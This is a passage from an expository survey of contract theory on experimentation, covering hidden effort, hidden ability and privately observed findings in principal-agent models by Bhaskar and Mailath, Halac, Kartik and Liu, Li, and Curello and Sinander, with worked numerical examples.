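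In the models of Bergemann and Hege and of Hörner and Samuelson, the principal should reward the agent early, because attractive later rewards give the agent a reason to misuse the money now. Economists usually recommend the opposite for long relationships, and *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) points out that the principal in the classic models uses her commitment to postpone rewards. The principal in the 2026 paper also favours early rewards, but for a different reason. She and the agent both want a breakthrough as soon as possible but disagree about how to look for it, and she uses her commitment to put the agent under time pressure.

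### Long jobs that no success brings to an end

In the example, the funding that a success would end accounts for most of the entrepreneur's reward, and the learning rent accounts for only a small part. But Bhaskar and Mailath show in *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2018; journal version 2019) that private learning is important in a long relationship, even though both parties will know the truth before long.

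Their model has no prize or final success. A firm installs new equipment, and neither the firm nor the worker knows whether the job is easy or hard. In each period the worker either works or shirks, the firm sees a result, and both revise their beliefs. The firm can commit only to the current period's pay. The worker dislikes risk but has no limited liability, so the firm can set his pay to leave him no better off than if he quit. If he shirks, the firm blames the poor results on the job, and its next offer will be too generous for a worker who knows the job is easier than the firm thinks.

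One of their numerical examples shows the size of the problem. A good result has probability 3/4 if the job is easy and the worker makes an effort, 1/2 if only one of these is true, and 1/4 if neither is. Suppose that both parties start with a belief of 0.5 that the job is easy, and the worker secretly shirks. After a good result, his belief is 0.667 and the firm's is 0.600. After a bad result, his is 0.400 and the firm's is 0.333. In both cases, he is more hopeful than the firm by 0.067.

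Effort raises the chance of a good result by 25 percentage points, so in the last period the worker's utility must be higher after a good result than after a bad one by four times his cost of effort. In earlier periods the firm must also offset his gain from being more hopeful. At a belief of 0.5, Bhaskar and Mailath's lower bound on this gain is one fifteenth of the cost of effort for each remaining period. In the first of sixteen periods, fifteen remain, so the gain is at least as large as the cost of effort. The difference in utility must therefore be at least eight times that cost, twice as much as in the last period.

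The value of the gap between the two beliefs keeps growing, even though the gap itself fades as results come in, because each period's pay affects the pay needed in the period before. A small advantage in the last period forces the firm to reward results more strongly in the second-to-last. Those stronger rewards make it more valuable to be the more hopeful party in that period, so the period before it needs stronger rewards still. Bhaskar and Mailath check this explanation by setting every later contract to the strength a one-period job would need. For a range of cases with two possible results, they prove that the total gain from holding a different belief then stays below a fixed limit, however long the job lasts.

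Stronger rewards expose the worker to more risk, and the firm has to pay him for bearing it. The firm's expected wage cost for a period rises at least in proportion to the time remaining, and exponentially if the worker's utility is logarithmic. In a long enough relationship, the firm therefore does better to let him shirk in some periods. The proof requires a restriction on how results depend on effort and difficulty, which always holds when only two results are possible. It also requires that the worker's prospects elsewhere do not depend too strongly on what the firm believes, because otherwise he would have a reason to work hard to protect them.

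The firm also cannot simply tolerate shirking at the start and demand effort near the end. Bhaskar and Mailath study a case where a new employer takes over each period and buys effort only if doing so is profitable in that period. At a belief of 0.65, the first employer buys effort if the job lasts one, two or four periods, but not if it lasts three or five. When later employers will tolerate shirking, the worker gains little from misleading the first one, so effort becomes cheap again.

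## Which contract is best when the agent also knows his own ability?

Bergemann and Hege's investors could not commit beyond the current funding round, whereas the principal in Halac and colleagues' model can commit to any payments and any stopping date. Because the model initially leaves out limited liability, she can also charge the agent an upfront fee or make him pay for failing. Only the agent knows his ability, λ.

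The agent is either able, with a high λ, or less able, with a low one. The principal knows both values of λ and the share μ of able agents among those she might hire. She offers a menu of two contracts, one designed for each type, and lets him choose. She loses nothing by doing this, since she can learn from his choice anything she could learn by asking him about his ability.

### Why an abler agent may have to stop sooner

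It is not always worth giving a more able agent more time. The table gives the expected value of each period's work, βλ, for four levels of ability in the running example, where the prior is 0.6 and a period costs 0.1.

| λ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Efficient number of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 4 |
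| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.185 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 2 |

An abler agent's work is worth more at any given belief about the project, but his failures are also stronger evidence that the project is bad. When an agent with λ = 0.8 fails, the odds that the project is good fall to a fifth, so the belief drops from 0.60 to 0.23 after one failure and to 0.06 after two. An agent with λ = 0.25 still has a belief of 0.46 after two failures, so his third attempt is worth making even though he is much less likely to succeed with a good project.

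Which effect is stronger depends on how long the project would run anyway. If work costs a lot or the prior is low, both agents should stop early, before the abler one has failed many times, and the abler agent should work longer than the other. If work costs little or the prior is high, the abler agent should stop first. Halac and colleagues can solve the problem completely only when the abler agent should work longer.

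### If only work or only ability is hidden

Suppose the principal can't see the agent's work but knows his ability. Let λ be 0.25 for the less able agent and 0.35 for the able one. If each works for the efficient number of periods, the project yields a surplus of 0.088 with the less able agent and 0.192 with the able one. The principal can keep all of this surplus by selling each agent the project at a price equal to the surplus it yields with him.

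Now suppose she can see his work but does not know his ability. She pays him 0.1 for every period he works and nothing for success, and stops the project after three or four periods, depending on the ability he reports. In either case he earns nothing beyond his costs, so he has no reason to lie.

In their 2013 slides, Halac and colleagues describe another scheme for the same situation, which gives the agent a positive reason to tell the truth. The able agent's contract rewards success, while the less able agent's contract pays him in advance and takes some of the money back if he succeeds. An able agent who posed as less able would succeed too often and lose money. The scheme requires the principal to see whether the agent works, because otherwise he would take the advance and do nothing.

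The principal captures the full surplus if she can observe either the agent's work or his ability. Halac and colleagues stress that she loses some of it only when both are hidden and there is also learning about whether the project can succeed.

### What an able agent gains by posing as less able

When both are hidden, the principal can't offer the project at the two prices of 0.088 and 0.192, because an able agent would choose the lower price. He would produce a surplus of 0.191 in the three periods that the cheaper contract allows and keep 0.103 after paying the price.

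The principal cannot design the less able agent's contract so that only a less able agent would want it. An able agent with λ = 0.35 can work at random with probability 5/7 each period. He then succeeds on a good project with probability 0.25 per period, the same as the less able agent. An able agent can therefore earn as much as a less able one from any contract, with less effort.

A less able agent can't imitate an able one in the same way, because he can't make himself succeed more often. The principal can make the able agent's contract as risky as she likes by adding a large penalty for failure and raising the initial payment. The higher payment offsets the penalty on average for an able agent, but not for a less able one, who expects to fail more often.

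Halac and colleagues prove that, as a result, the able agent works for the efficient number of periods, while the less able one usually works for fewer than is efficient and never for more. Only the able agent earns a rent. The less able agent's time can be efficient because the principal can only add or remove whole periods, but when periods are very short, he always works for less than the efficient time. The principal shortens the less able agent's contract so that able agents will not take it, much as an airline that cannot tell its customers apart may make its cheapest seats uncomfortable so that business travellers will not buy them.

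The principal cannot gain by making the less able agent work too long to deter able agents from taking his contract, even when the able agent ought to stop first and would dislike the extra periods. Halac and colleagues prove that if the less able agent's contract runs past the efficient date, she can always remove its last period in a way that raises the surplus and lowers the able agent's rent, whatever the able agent would have done in that period.

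### The menu for λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.35

The next table gives the best menu for each length of the less able agent's contract, assuming no discounting. The less able agent pays the fee at the outset and receives the bonus if he succeeds. The able agent can buy the project for the price in the fifth column, work for up to four periods and keep the whole prize of 1.

| Less able agent's periods | His bonus | His fee | Able agent's rent | Able agent's price | Best if the share of able agents is |
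|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.100 | below 32% |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 32–48% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.152 | 48–56% |
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.192 | above 56% |

The less able agent would not buy the project outright, even at the lowest price of 0.100, because it is worth only 0.088 to him.

The thresholds come from Halac, Kartik and Liu's *Supplementary Appendix for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*, which gives the principal's gain from adding one more period to the less able agent's contract. After n periods, the extra rent for an able agent is

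β₀(1 − λ_H)ⁿ × (λ_H − λ_L) × c/(β_L λ_L)

where H and L mark the able and the less able agent, and β_L is the less able agent's belief after n failures. The first factor is the probability that the project is good and an able agent has not yet succeeded. The second is his advantage in a period of work. The third is the bonus that would just cover a less able agent's cost in the added period. For the third period this comes to 0.2535 × 0.1 × 0.874, or 0.022.

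The third period also adds 0.011 to the surplus from a less able agent, as in the running example. The principal gets this gain only if the agent turns out to be less able and pays the extra rent only if he turns out to be able. She therefore adds the period if

(1 − μ) × 0.0106 > μ × 0.0222

which holds when μ is below 0.324. The same calculation gives 0.483 for the second period and 0.556 for the first. Discounting would shrink both sides by the same factor, so the thresholds do not depend on how patient the parties are.

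When able agents are common enough, the principal excludes the less able ones, even though a less able agent could produce a surplus of 0.088. An able agent then has nobody to imitate, so he earns no rent either. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) point out in *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”* that their descriptions of the best contracts had assumed, without saying so, that the principal does not exclude less able agents.

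The shorter contracts again depend on the principal's commitment not to extend them. An agent who chooses the two-period contract reveals that he is less able, so after two failures both parties would like to add a third attempt. But an able agent who expected this extension would be more tempted to pose as less able, and the principal would have to leave him a larger rent from the start.

### More able agents can mean fewer successes

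Under the best menu, a larger share of able agents can make projects less likely to succeed, although under the efficient rule it makes success more likely. If 30 per cent of agents are able, the best menu has the less able ones work for three periods, and 39 per cent of all projects succeed. If 60 per cent are able, the principal turns the less able agents away, and only 30 per cent of projects succeed, compared with 43 per cent under the efficient rule.

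Halac and colleagues conclude that a higher rate of innovation doesn't necessarily mean that the people or ideas behind it are better. They offer this as one possible reason why farmers in poor countries adopt new technology so rarely. They also predict that success rates will differ more between agents when both effort and ability are hidden. In the example with equal numbers of each type, an able agent succeeds 49 per cent of the time, the same as under the efficient rule, while a less able one succeeds 15 per cent of the time instead of 35.

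The less able agent's contract gets longer, if it changes at all, when the prior or his own λ rises, and shorter when work costs more. An increase in the able agent's λ can lengthen or shorten it. An abler agent has a larger advantage in every period he works, but he is also more likely to have succeeded before a late period arrives, so extending the less able agent's contract may add less to the able agent's rent. In an example from the appendix, the prior is 0.95, work costs 0.215, the discount factor is 0.8, one agent in ten is able, and the less able agent's λ is 0.25. As the able agent's λ rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and then to 0.55, the less able agent's contract goes from three periods to four and then to zero. (The appendix gives five as the less able agent's efficient number of periods, but the stopping rule gives four, so he works efficiently when the able agent's λ is 0.50.) The contract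 drops to zero because the rent from the less able agent's first period always increases with the able agent's λ. At 0.55, that first period costs the principal more than all the later periods can earn back.

### Bonuses, penalties and buying back the result

The less able agent's bonuses of 0.667, 0.756 and 0.874 are the same as under limited liability, where the principal kept bonuses low because she couldn't charge for them. Here she can charge for them, but she keeps them low to limit the able agent's rent. Suppose she raised the bonus in the three-period contract from 0.874 to 1, and raised the fee until the less able agent was no better off than before. An able agent who took this contract would succeed 44 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for a less able one, so he would gain more from the higher bonus than he lost through the higher fee, and his rent would rise from 0.092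 to 0.103. The principal therefore gives the less able agent just enough reason to work in each period.

If there is discounting and the able agent should work longer than the less able one, the unique best bonuses for the less able agent follow the same rule as Li's. The last bonus just covers his cost. Each earlier bonus is (1 − δ) times the amount that would just cover his cost in that period, plus δ times the next bonus, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the bonuses are again 0.843, 0.862 and 0.874. They rise because each failure makes him more doubtful that the project can succeed, but they rise slowly because he would otherwise put off working to wait for a larger bonus.

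The contract pays more for a late success than for an early one, but the agent is not better off succeeding late, because the increase is smaller than what he loses by receiving the money later.

The principal can achieve exactly the same incentives with penalties. She pays the agent in advance and charges him for each period that ends without a success:

before the last period: (1 − δ) × c/(β_t λ)

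in the last period: c/(β_T λ)

Here T is the last period, and β and λ are the less able agent's. With δ = 0.9, the three penalties are 0.067, 0.076 and 0.874. The last is much larger because a success in period 1 or 2 also spares the agent every later penalty, while a success in period 3 spares him only one. The discounted penalties that a success in each period avoids add up to the bonus for that period. Without discounting, only the final penalty remains. The less able agent would then receive 0.830 in advance and pay back 0.874 if he had not succeeded after three periods. As under the bonus contract, he would end up with 0.830 after a success and lose 0.044 after failure.

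Halac and colleagues compare this arrangement to a book contract, in which a publisher pays the author an advance and may reclaim it if he does not deliver an acceptable manuscript by the deadline. However, a penalty contract must be enforceable, because once the agent has the advance, he would walk away in any period if he legally could, rather than risk the penalty. A bonus contract avoids this problem because the agent pays his fee at the start and can only gain from then on.

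The bonus contract can also be read as a sale in which the principal sells the project to the agent and commits to buy back the result at prices that depend on when he delivers it. Large agricultural companies make similar arrangements with farmers in many developing countries. They sell the farmers seed or fertiliser and agree in advance what they will pay for the crop if it meets their standards for quality and delivery. The resemblance supports the model only loosely, since a company might fix prices in advance for other reasons, such as protecting farmers from a fall in the market. A stronger test would be whether buy-back prices rise with the date of success, as the formula predicts. Halac and colleagues suggest that field experiments could examine this.

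For the able agent, many contracts work equally well. His contract only has to make him work efficiently, give him his rent and deter the less able agent from choosing it. In the example, an outright sale does all three.

### What would an impostor do?

To find the cheapest menu, the principal has to know how much an able agent could earn from the less able agent's contract. In an ordinary sale she would know, since a customer who buys the smaller package gets what is in it. But an agent who takes the other type's contract still decides when to work. His best plan and the best payments depend on each other, so the principal cannot work out either one first.

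A more able agent may work less. Suppose that a two-period contract promises a bonus of 1.4 for success in period 1 and 3 for success in period 2. A less able agent would expect 0.363 from working in both periods and 0.350 from waiting for the second, so he would work in both. An able agent would expect 0.524 from working in both and 0.530 from waiting, so he would idle in period 1. He has more to lose from an early success because he is more likely to win the larger bonus later. The proof must cover bonuses larger than the prize because, without limited liability, the principal could recover them through the fee.

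Halac and colleagues get round this by assuming that an able agent who takes the less able agent's contract works in every period of it, and checking afterwards that this is true. The principal then maximises the surplus minus a rent that she can calculate. In the solution, the less able agent is indifferent between working and idling in each period, because any stronger incentive would only add to the able agent's rent.

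This step uses penalties because they are easier to adjust than bonuses. If the principal reduces the penalty in one period, the agent minds reaching that period less, so he also has less reason to work in the periods before it. She can correct for this by changing only the penalty in the period immediately before. If she reduces a bonus, the agent has more reason to work earlier, and she has to change every earlier bonus to keep his incentives the same.

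When the able agent should work longer than the less able one, he is more likely to succeed in every period of the less able agent's contract, even if he has worked and failed in all the earlier periods. In the example, his chances of success are 0.210, 0.173 and 0.136, compared with 0.150, 0.132 and 0.114 for the less able agent. The contract makes the less able agent just willing to work, so the able agent is more than willing and works in every period, as guessed. The simplified problem therefore has the same solution as the original one.

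### When the able agent should stop first

This argument fails if the able agent has λ = 0.8. His chances of success on three successive attempts, if the earlier ones fail, are 0.480, 0.185 and 0.045, so by period 3 he is far more pessimistic than a less able agent who has also failed twice. If he took the three-period contract with its bonus of 0.874, he would make two attempts and then idle, because a third would cost him 0.100 and earn him an expected 0.040.

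The less able agent's third period is more expensive for the principal because the able agent can idle in it. If the able agent had to work in that period, lengthening the contract from two periods to three would add 0.012 to his rent. Because he can skip it, the extension adds 0.037, so the formula for the extra rent no longer holds for that period.

With discounting, an able agent who takes the less able agent's contract may do best to work, rest and then work again. Halac and colleagues give an example with a prior of 0.86, a cost of 0.1, and abilities of 0.75 and 0.95, in which the less able agent works for three periods. An able agent who took his contract would work in two of them. Which two depends on the discount factor, but working in the first and third is always one of his best plans. When he is patient but still discounts the future, working in the first two is not. Halac and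 colleagues found no general way to narrow down these plans, so for this case the form of the best contract remains unknown when the parties discount the future. Their result that the able agent works efficiently and the less able one never works too long still holds.

The problem becomes tractable without discounting. If the contract has a single penalty at the end, or equivalently a constant bonus, an agent cares only about how many periods he works, not which ones, so we can suppose that he works first and idles afterwards. Halac and colleagues show that the best contract takes this single-penalty form. Applying their method to abilities of λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.8, we find that the less able agent works for the efficient three periods as long as fewer than about 22 per cent of agents are able. Above that share, the principal switches almost directly to hiring only able agents. She stops hiring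 the less able agent at a lower share than she would if able agents had λ = 0.35, because even one period of work for him would give an agent with λ = 0.8 a rent of 0.220.

The principal may want to give the less able agent a larger bonus than he needs to keep working. Suppose the prior is 0.5, the two abilities are 0.5 and 0.7, and the less able agent's contract lasts for two periods. A bonus of 0.600 is just enough to keep him working. But an able agent who took the contract would work only once for this bonus, so he would fail more often than a less able agent who works twice. Raising the bonus and the fee together hurts the agent who fails more often, here the able one. The principal can raise the bonus to 0.619, the point at which the able agent becomes willing to work a second time, and this lowers the able agent's rent from 0.0600 to 0.0595. The effect disappears when periods are very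 short, so it has little practical value for writing contracts.

### Changing the assumptions

**Limited liability.** If the agent can never pay the principal, the able agent can no longer buy the project, and his contract becomes inefficient too. Halac and colleagues analyse the case without discounting in which the able agent should work longer than the less able one. Neither type works past his efficient date, and the less able agent never works longer than the able one. In the running example, with λ = 0.25 and 0.35 and a quarter of agents able, both types stop one period too early. The less able agent works for two periods with a bonus of 0.756, and the able one works for three periods with a bonus of 0.752.

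Both types now usually earn a rent. In their 2017 note, Halac and colleagues add an exception they had overlooked. A less able agent who works for only one period earns no rent, because with no later period to wait for, he will work for a bonus that just covers his cost. They expect similar results under a milder rule that would let the principal take back the agent's advance but nothing more.

Suppose that only the agent sees a success, and that he can prove it but can also hide it for a while. If the bonus rose quickly enough, he would hide his success, rest for a period and then collect the larger bonus. The best bonuses never rise that fast. With a discount factor of 0.9, the period-3 bonus of 0.874 is worth only 0.787 in period 2, less than the 0.862 he could collect then. Under a penalty contract, he also wants to reveal his success because doing so ends the penalties. The principal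 therefore loses nothing by relying on the agent to report success, provided that she chooses one of these menus. Some other contracts that would be just as good if she could see the success herself would give the agent a reason to hide it.

Halac and colleagues also consider a project that is certainly good, so that there is nothing to learn and both types should work until they succeed or reach some outside deadline. The less able agent then either works until the deadline or is not hired. With abilities of 0.25 and 0.35 and a cost of 0.1, he works until the deadline whenever fewer than 79 per cent of agents are the more able type.

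This is because late periods matter much more for a less able agent. After ten failed periods on a good project, he is about four times as likely as an able agent to still be working. Ending his contract then would lose the principal a good deal of surplus and save her little rent. But when the project may be bad, she gives up little by cutting late work, because both parties have almost lost faith in the project by then. So her reason for shortening the contract of an agent she is willing to hire is doubt about the project.

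**Other private information.** The agent may know his cost of effort instead of his ability. An agent with a lower cost should always work longer, since his failures are no more informative than anyone else's, so the harder case never arises and the guess-and-check method is enough. The later paper *Funding the Real Deal* studies hidden costs of effort in a related model and also derives a menu of contracts, each with its own initial payment, deadline and schedule of rewards.

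The agent may also have seen some evidence about the project before he signs. If ability is the same for everyone, the more hopeful agent should always work longer, and Halac and colleagues say that their approach covers this case. But the conclusion that no agent works longer than is efficient depends on the project ending with the experiments. In *Rewarding success and failure*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026) add a production stage after the experiments and find that the principal may want a less hopeful agent to experiment for longer than is efficient.

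## Why would an agent hide good news?

In Halac and colleagues' model, an able agent wants to pass as a less able one before he signs the contract. An agent can develop a similar motive while he works. Suppose a scientist sees a reading in the second month that convinces him the drug can work. He now needs a smaller bonus to keep going, and the firm would know this if he reported the reading. If he says nothing, the firm counts another failed month and keeps paying him the larger bonus that a scientist with doubts would need.

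In Li's model, each period of work on a good project produces a finding with probability q and a success with probability λ. The finding earns no money and does not end the project, and the agent can report it at once, later or never.

Work on a good project is always worth its cost in this model. A bad project can still succeed, but working on it costs more than it is worth. Under the first best, an agent who has learned that the project is good therefore works until he succeeds, while an agent who hasn't learned this gives up after enough failures.

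In Li's example, work costs 1 per period, a success is worth 8, and there is no discounting. A good project succeeds with probability 0.5 per period and a bad one with probability 0.1. Only a good project can yield a finding, which it does with probability 0.1 per period. The parties initially believe the project is good with probability 0.75. A period with neither a success nor a finding has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the project is good and 0.9 if it is bad, so it halves the odds that the project is good. Over two such periods, the agent's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and then to 0.43, and his chance of success in the next period falls from 0.40 to 0.34 and then to 0.27. By the first-best rule, he should try six times before giving up.

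### If both parties could see a finding

Once both parties know that the project is good, each period of work succeeds with probability 0.5, so a bonus of 2 exactly covers the agent's cost. He earns no rent, and idling can't make him more hopeful.

Until a finding arrives, the principal must offer a constant bonus, as in the running example. Its size depends on the last period in which she wants the agent to work. In Li's example her best choice is three periods, which requires a bonus of 1/0.271, or 3.68. If no finding has arrived by then, the work stops. If one has arrived, she pays a bonus of 2 from the next period on, and the agent works until he succeeds.

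### Why the agent keeps quiet

This contract fails if only the agent can see findings. Suppose he has a finding in period 1. If he reports it, his bonus drops to 2 and he earns nothing beyond his costs. If he keeps quiet, he can work in periods 2 and 3 for a bonus of 3.68. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so at that bonus it is worth 0.84 to him after costs. Half the time he will need a second attempt, which brings his expected gain from keeping quiet to 1.26. He can still report the finding at the end of period 3, when the high bonuses end.

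The opposite lie does not pay. An agent without a finding who claims to have one gets the bonus of 2, which he expects to earn with probability 0.40 at best. Work that costs him 1 would bring in 0.80, so he would idle and earn nothing. Li also considers findings that come with evidence nobody can forge, such as a laboratory record. The agent then can't invent a finding, but he can still hide one. The best contract stays the same, and the principal is no better off. (False claims of progress are a greater danger in models where the agent benefits from idling, and there the principal may want to end projects at random.)

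### A bonus that depends only on the date

To hear about a finding from period 1, the principal has to make reporting it worth at least 1.26 to the agent. She could add a payment for the report or raise the bonuses that follow it. Or she could pay 3.68 in each of the first three periods and 2 afterwards, whether or not he has reported anything. His pay would then not depend on a report, so she would not need to ask for one. After period 3, an agent with a finding would carry on, but an agent without one would stop because 2 is too little for him.

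Under this contract the agent's rent rises from 0.616 to 0.677, but the principal can recover most of the increase. A finding is now valuable to the agent because it lets him work for the remaining high bonuses knowing that the project is good. The chance of a finding gives him an extra reason to work, so the principal can cut the bonuses in periods 1 and 2 from 3.68 to 3.57 and 3.61.

| Contract | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Later | Agent's rent |
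|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see findings: bonus before one | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | no work | 0.616 |
| Both see findings: bonus after one | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | included above |
| Private findings: first attempt | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.677 |
| Private findings: best contract | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 | 0.618 |

Li's main theorem is that no contract gives the principal more than announcing one list of bonuses at the start and paying them by date. He calls this a posted bonus sequence, by analogy with a shop's posted price. The alternatives he considers include wages, severance pay, payments for reports, bonuses that depend on when the agent reported, and contracts in which the principal randomises. The periods with high bonuses are the research stage, and the rest is the development stage.

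In the example, 28 per cent of projects reach the development stage without a success. The agent has a finding in about one in eleven of these and keeps working on them, but gives up on the rest. The principal doesn't know which kind of project she has until a success arrives, but she doesn't need to, since she pays only for success.

Li argues that the principal can't do better by listening to the agent. The first part of the argument is that she wants to keep the reward for a finding as low as possible, because that reward is most attractive to an agent who has already cheated. For each success he expects in period 2, an agent who has worked as agreed expects 0.088 findings that come without a success. An agent who idled in period 1 is more hopeful and expects 0.094. An agent who has been hiding a finding since period 1 already has something to report, so he collects the reward whenever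 he doesn't succeed, which is half the time.

Suppose the principal cuts the value of reporting in period 2 by 1 and raises that period's bonus for success by 0.088. The honest agent is exactly as well off as before, but one who idled loses 0.002 and one who hid a finding loses 0.456. Both kinds of cheating are now less attractive, so the principal can save money elsewhere. She can keep making this change until a further cut would lead an agent to hide a new finding.

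At that point, reporting a finding is worth exactly as much to the agent as hiding it. A single posted sequence of bonuses automatically gives every agent with a finding what he would get by staying silent. Each of these agents is certain that the project is good, no matter when he made his finding, so they all value the remaining bonuses equally.

Some contracts that use reports are as good as the posted sequence. In one of Li's examples, the principal pays 0.186 for a report in period 1, then bonuses between 3.04 and 3.14 for the next seven periods. The agent and the principal each expect the same payoff as under the posted sequence, so even a small cost of writing or reading reports would make the posted sequence better.

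### Why the bonus rises

In the running example, the bonus rose over time only because of discounting. Here it rises even without discounting. The agent's growing doubt cannot be the reason, because doubt alone leads to a constant bonus.

The reason is that a finding loses value to the agent as the research stage runs down. In the example, a finding in period 1 is worth 1.23 to him because two periods of high bonuses remain. A finding in period 2 is worth 0.84, and one in period 3 is worth nothing. The prospect of a finding therefore gives him less and less reason to work, and the bonus for success has to make up the difference. Without discounting, the increase from one period to the next is

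(findings expected per success) × (fall in the value of a finding)

where the first factor counts only findings that arrive without a success. From period 1 to period 2 this comes to 0.094 × 0.38, or 0.04, and from period 2 to period 3 to 0.088 × 0.84, or 0.07. Discounting adds to the rise, as it did in the running example.

### When information makes both parties worse off

If the parties could achieve the first best, a higher chance of findings would always benefit them, because they would learn sooner whether to go on. Under the best contract, it may leave both worse off. In one of Li's examples, the chance of a finding in a good project rises from 0.35 to 0.40 per period, which raises the first-best surplus slightly, from 2.618 to 2.622. Under the best contract, however, the principal cuts the research stage from three periods to two. Her payoff falls from 2.245 to 2.240, and the agent's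 falls from 0.250 to 0.077.

When findings are common, a period without one is stronger evidence that the project is bad. An agent who idles doesn't get this evidence, so he stays more optimistic than the principal by a wider margin, and she must pay him a larger rent to keep him working. She reduces the rent by stopping the project earlier. Li shows that this earlier stopping can occur whether findings are private or public.

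Secrecy of findings never helps the principal, since she could offer any of the same contracts if she saw the findings herself, but her loss from it may be very small. In the main example she loses 0.002 out of an expected profit of about 3.34. She loses nothing if she would have stopped the research after one or two periods anyway, or if a bad project can never succeed, as in the running example. In the second case, successes and findings both come only from good projects, so a hopeful agent and a doubtful one expect the same number of findings per success. The principal can therefore shift pay from success to findings without making idling more tempting.

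The agent can lose more than the principal does when he is able to hide his findings. In Li's second example, a good project succeeds with probability 0.25 and yields a finding with probability 0.2, and the parties start with a belief of 0.95 that the project is good. The principal would allow six periods of research if findings were public, but she allows only five when they are private, because she has to leave the agent a rent after a finding, which makes every research period cost her more. His payoff falls from 0.347 to 0.208. By our calculation hers falls by only 0.004, so he would have far more reason than she would to make the findings public.

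All of this relies on the principal's ability to commit to future bonuses. If she can promise only the current period's bonus, she will offer the lowest possible one as soon as she hears of a finding. So the agent stays silent as long as a higher bonus is still to come, and Li gives an example in which he never reports a finding while it could still affect his pay.

### Other kinds of finding

The model's most restrictive assumption is that a finding proves the project is good. Most promising test results leave some doubt. If a bad project can produce findings too, the agent keeps learning after he has made one, and he can again stay hopeful by idling. The principal then has to decide how long the agent should work after a finding in each period, and the agent can combine idling and silence in many ways. Li has no general solution for this case. In one example, a finding is only twice as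 likely in a good project as in a bad one, and a posted sequence of bonuses (10.36, 10.44 and 10.30) still appears to be best, although Li established part of this numerically. He also proves that a posted sequence is nearly optimal when findings are nearly conclusive.

Suppose instead that a finding proves the project bad. If such findings are common enough, a period without one makes the agent more hopeful. An agent who idled is then less hopeful than the principal thinks, so she doesn't have to pay a learning rent. She can offer bonuses that just cover an honest agent's cost. An agent who knows the project is bad will not work for them, which is what she wants, and she keeps the whole first-best surplus. (If a period without a finding is still discouraging, she can also achieve this by paying for a bad finding, provided that the agent can prove he has one.)

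This changes if even a bad project is worth working on. An agent who knows he will succeed only one time in ten needs a bonus of ten times his cost. If the principal offers that bonus to anyone who reports bad news, an agent without bad news will claim to have some. He too is feigning pessimism, but with a false report instead of silence. In Li's solution for the case without discounting, the principal lets agents with bad news stop if the prize is below a certain threshold. Above it, she offers everyone the high bonus and accepts the rent that more hopeful agents will earn.

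A finding might also arrive without any work, for example if the scientist hears about related research that only he can interpret. The prospect of a finding then makes work less attractive, because a success could end the project before the finding arrives. For a research stage of a given length, the posted bonuses are the same as in the main model. There, they are lower than the principal would need if she could see the findings, but here they are higher, except in the last research period. If nobody minds waiting, she should pay for no research and let the agent begin work when he has a finding.

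Finally, the agent may also be able to hide a success. Without discounting, he would hold back an early success to collect a later, larger bonus, so the bonuses can no longer rise. Li shows that, for a research stage of a given length, the principal does best either to pay a constant bonus during research and drop it to the low level afterwards, or to pay the same bonus forever. Paying the same bonus forever is always best if successes in a bad project are at least as frequent as findings in a good one. This condition holds in the main example, where she would pay 3.56 in every period and leave the agent a rent of 0.628. An agent without a finding would still stop after period 3, because 3.56 would no longer cover his cost.

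### When the principal needs to be told

Li's principal doesn't need reports because the agent acts on the finding himself. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) studies a principal who cannot use the news until she hears it. In one of the paper's examples, a manager sees that a member of his team has acquired a skill that would make her more productive elsewhere in the firm. He can prove this to headquarters, but he would rather keep her on his team. In the main model, the news arrives at a random time, and the agent gets it without effort.

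In any mechanism that headquarters could not improve on, the manager is indifferent between speaking at once, speaking later and never speaking. Curello and Sinander prove that headquarters should set a deadline. A manager who stays silent keeps the worker until the deadline and then loses her for good, even if she has learned nothing she could use elsewhere. If he speaks before the deadline, he receives exactly what keeping her until then would have been worth. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a manager who speaks five years before the deadline receives 39 per cent of the value of keeping her for ever, and one who speaks a year before it receives 10 per cent.

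A deadline costs headquarters less than spreading the same total benefit evenly over time. The manager gets all of the benefit early, so he has less to lose as time passes, and headquarters needs to pay him less for later news. The drawback is that after the deadline, a worker may sit in a post where she produces nothing.

The sharp deadline is exactly optimal only when the principal's payoff before the news rises linearly with the agent's. Otherwise, the principal may do better by reducing the agent's benefits gradually. Curello and Sinander apply this to unemployment insurance, where a worker may hide a job offer to keep drawing benefits. They note that Germany, France and Sweden pay generous benefits up to a deadline, while Italy tapers them.

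Li's schedule also has a date after which pay drops, and his agent is likewise indifferent between reporting news and staying silent. But Li's drop is meant to stop an agent who has found nothing from working any longer, and the bonuses before it have to rise because the agent must keep working while he learns. Curello and Sinander report that their results still hold if the breakthrough depends on hidden effort. The main difference therefore seems to be who can act on the news, more than whether producing it takes effort. A firm that only wants its scientist to carry on can leave that decision to him, but Li's argument for ignoring reports does not cover a firm that needs to hear about a promising result so it can bring in a second team.

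### Do research grants fit the model?

Li's main real-world example is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. NIH collects a progress report every year and uses it to decide whether a project should continue. But it generally sets each year's funding when it first makes the award and does not adjust it based on what the researcher has found. Li regards this as consistent with his result that information should guide whether work continues, not how much the work pays.

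The resemblance is limited, because a grant pays for the work, whatever the result. In Li's model, the principal pays only after a success, and the theorem is about the size of that payment. A funder might fix annual budgets in advance simply because it has to plan its spending and can estimate what salaries and equipment will cost.

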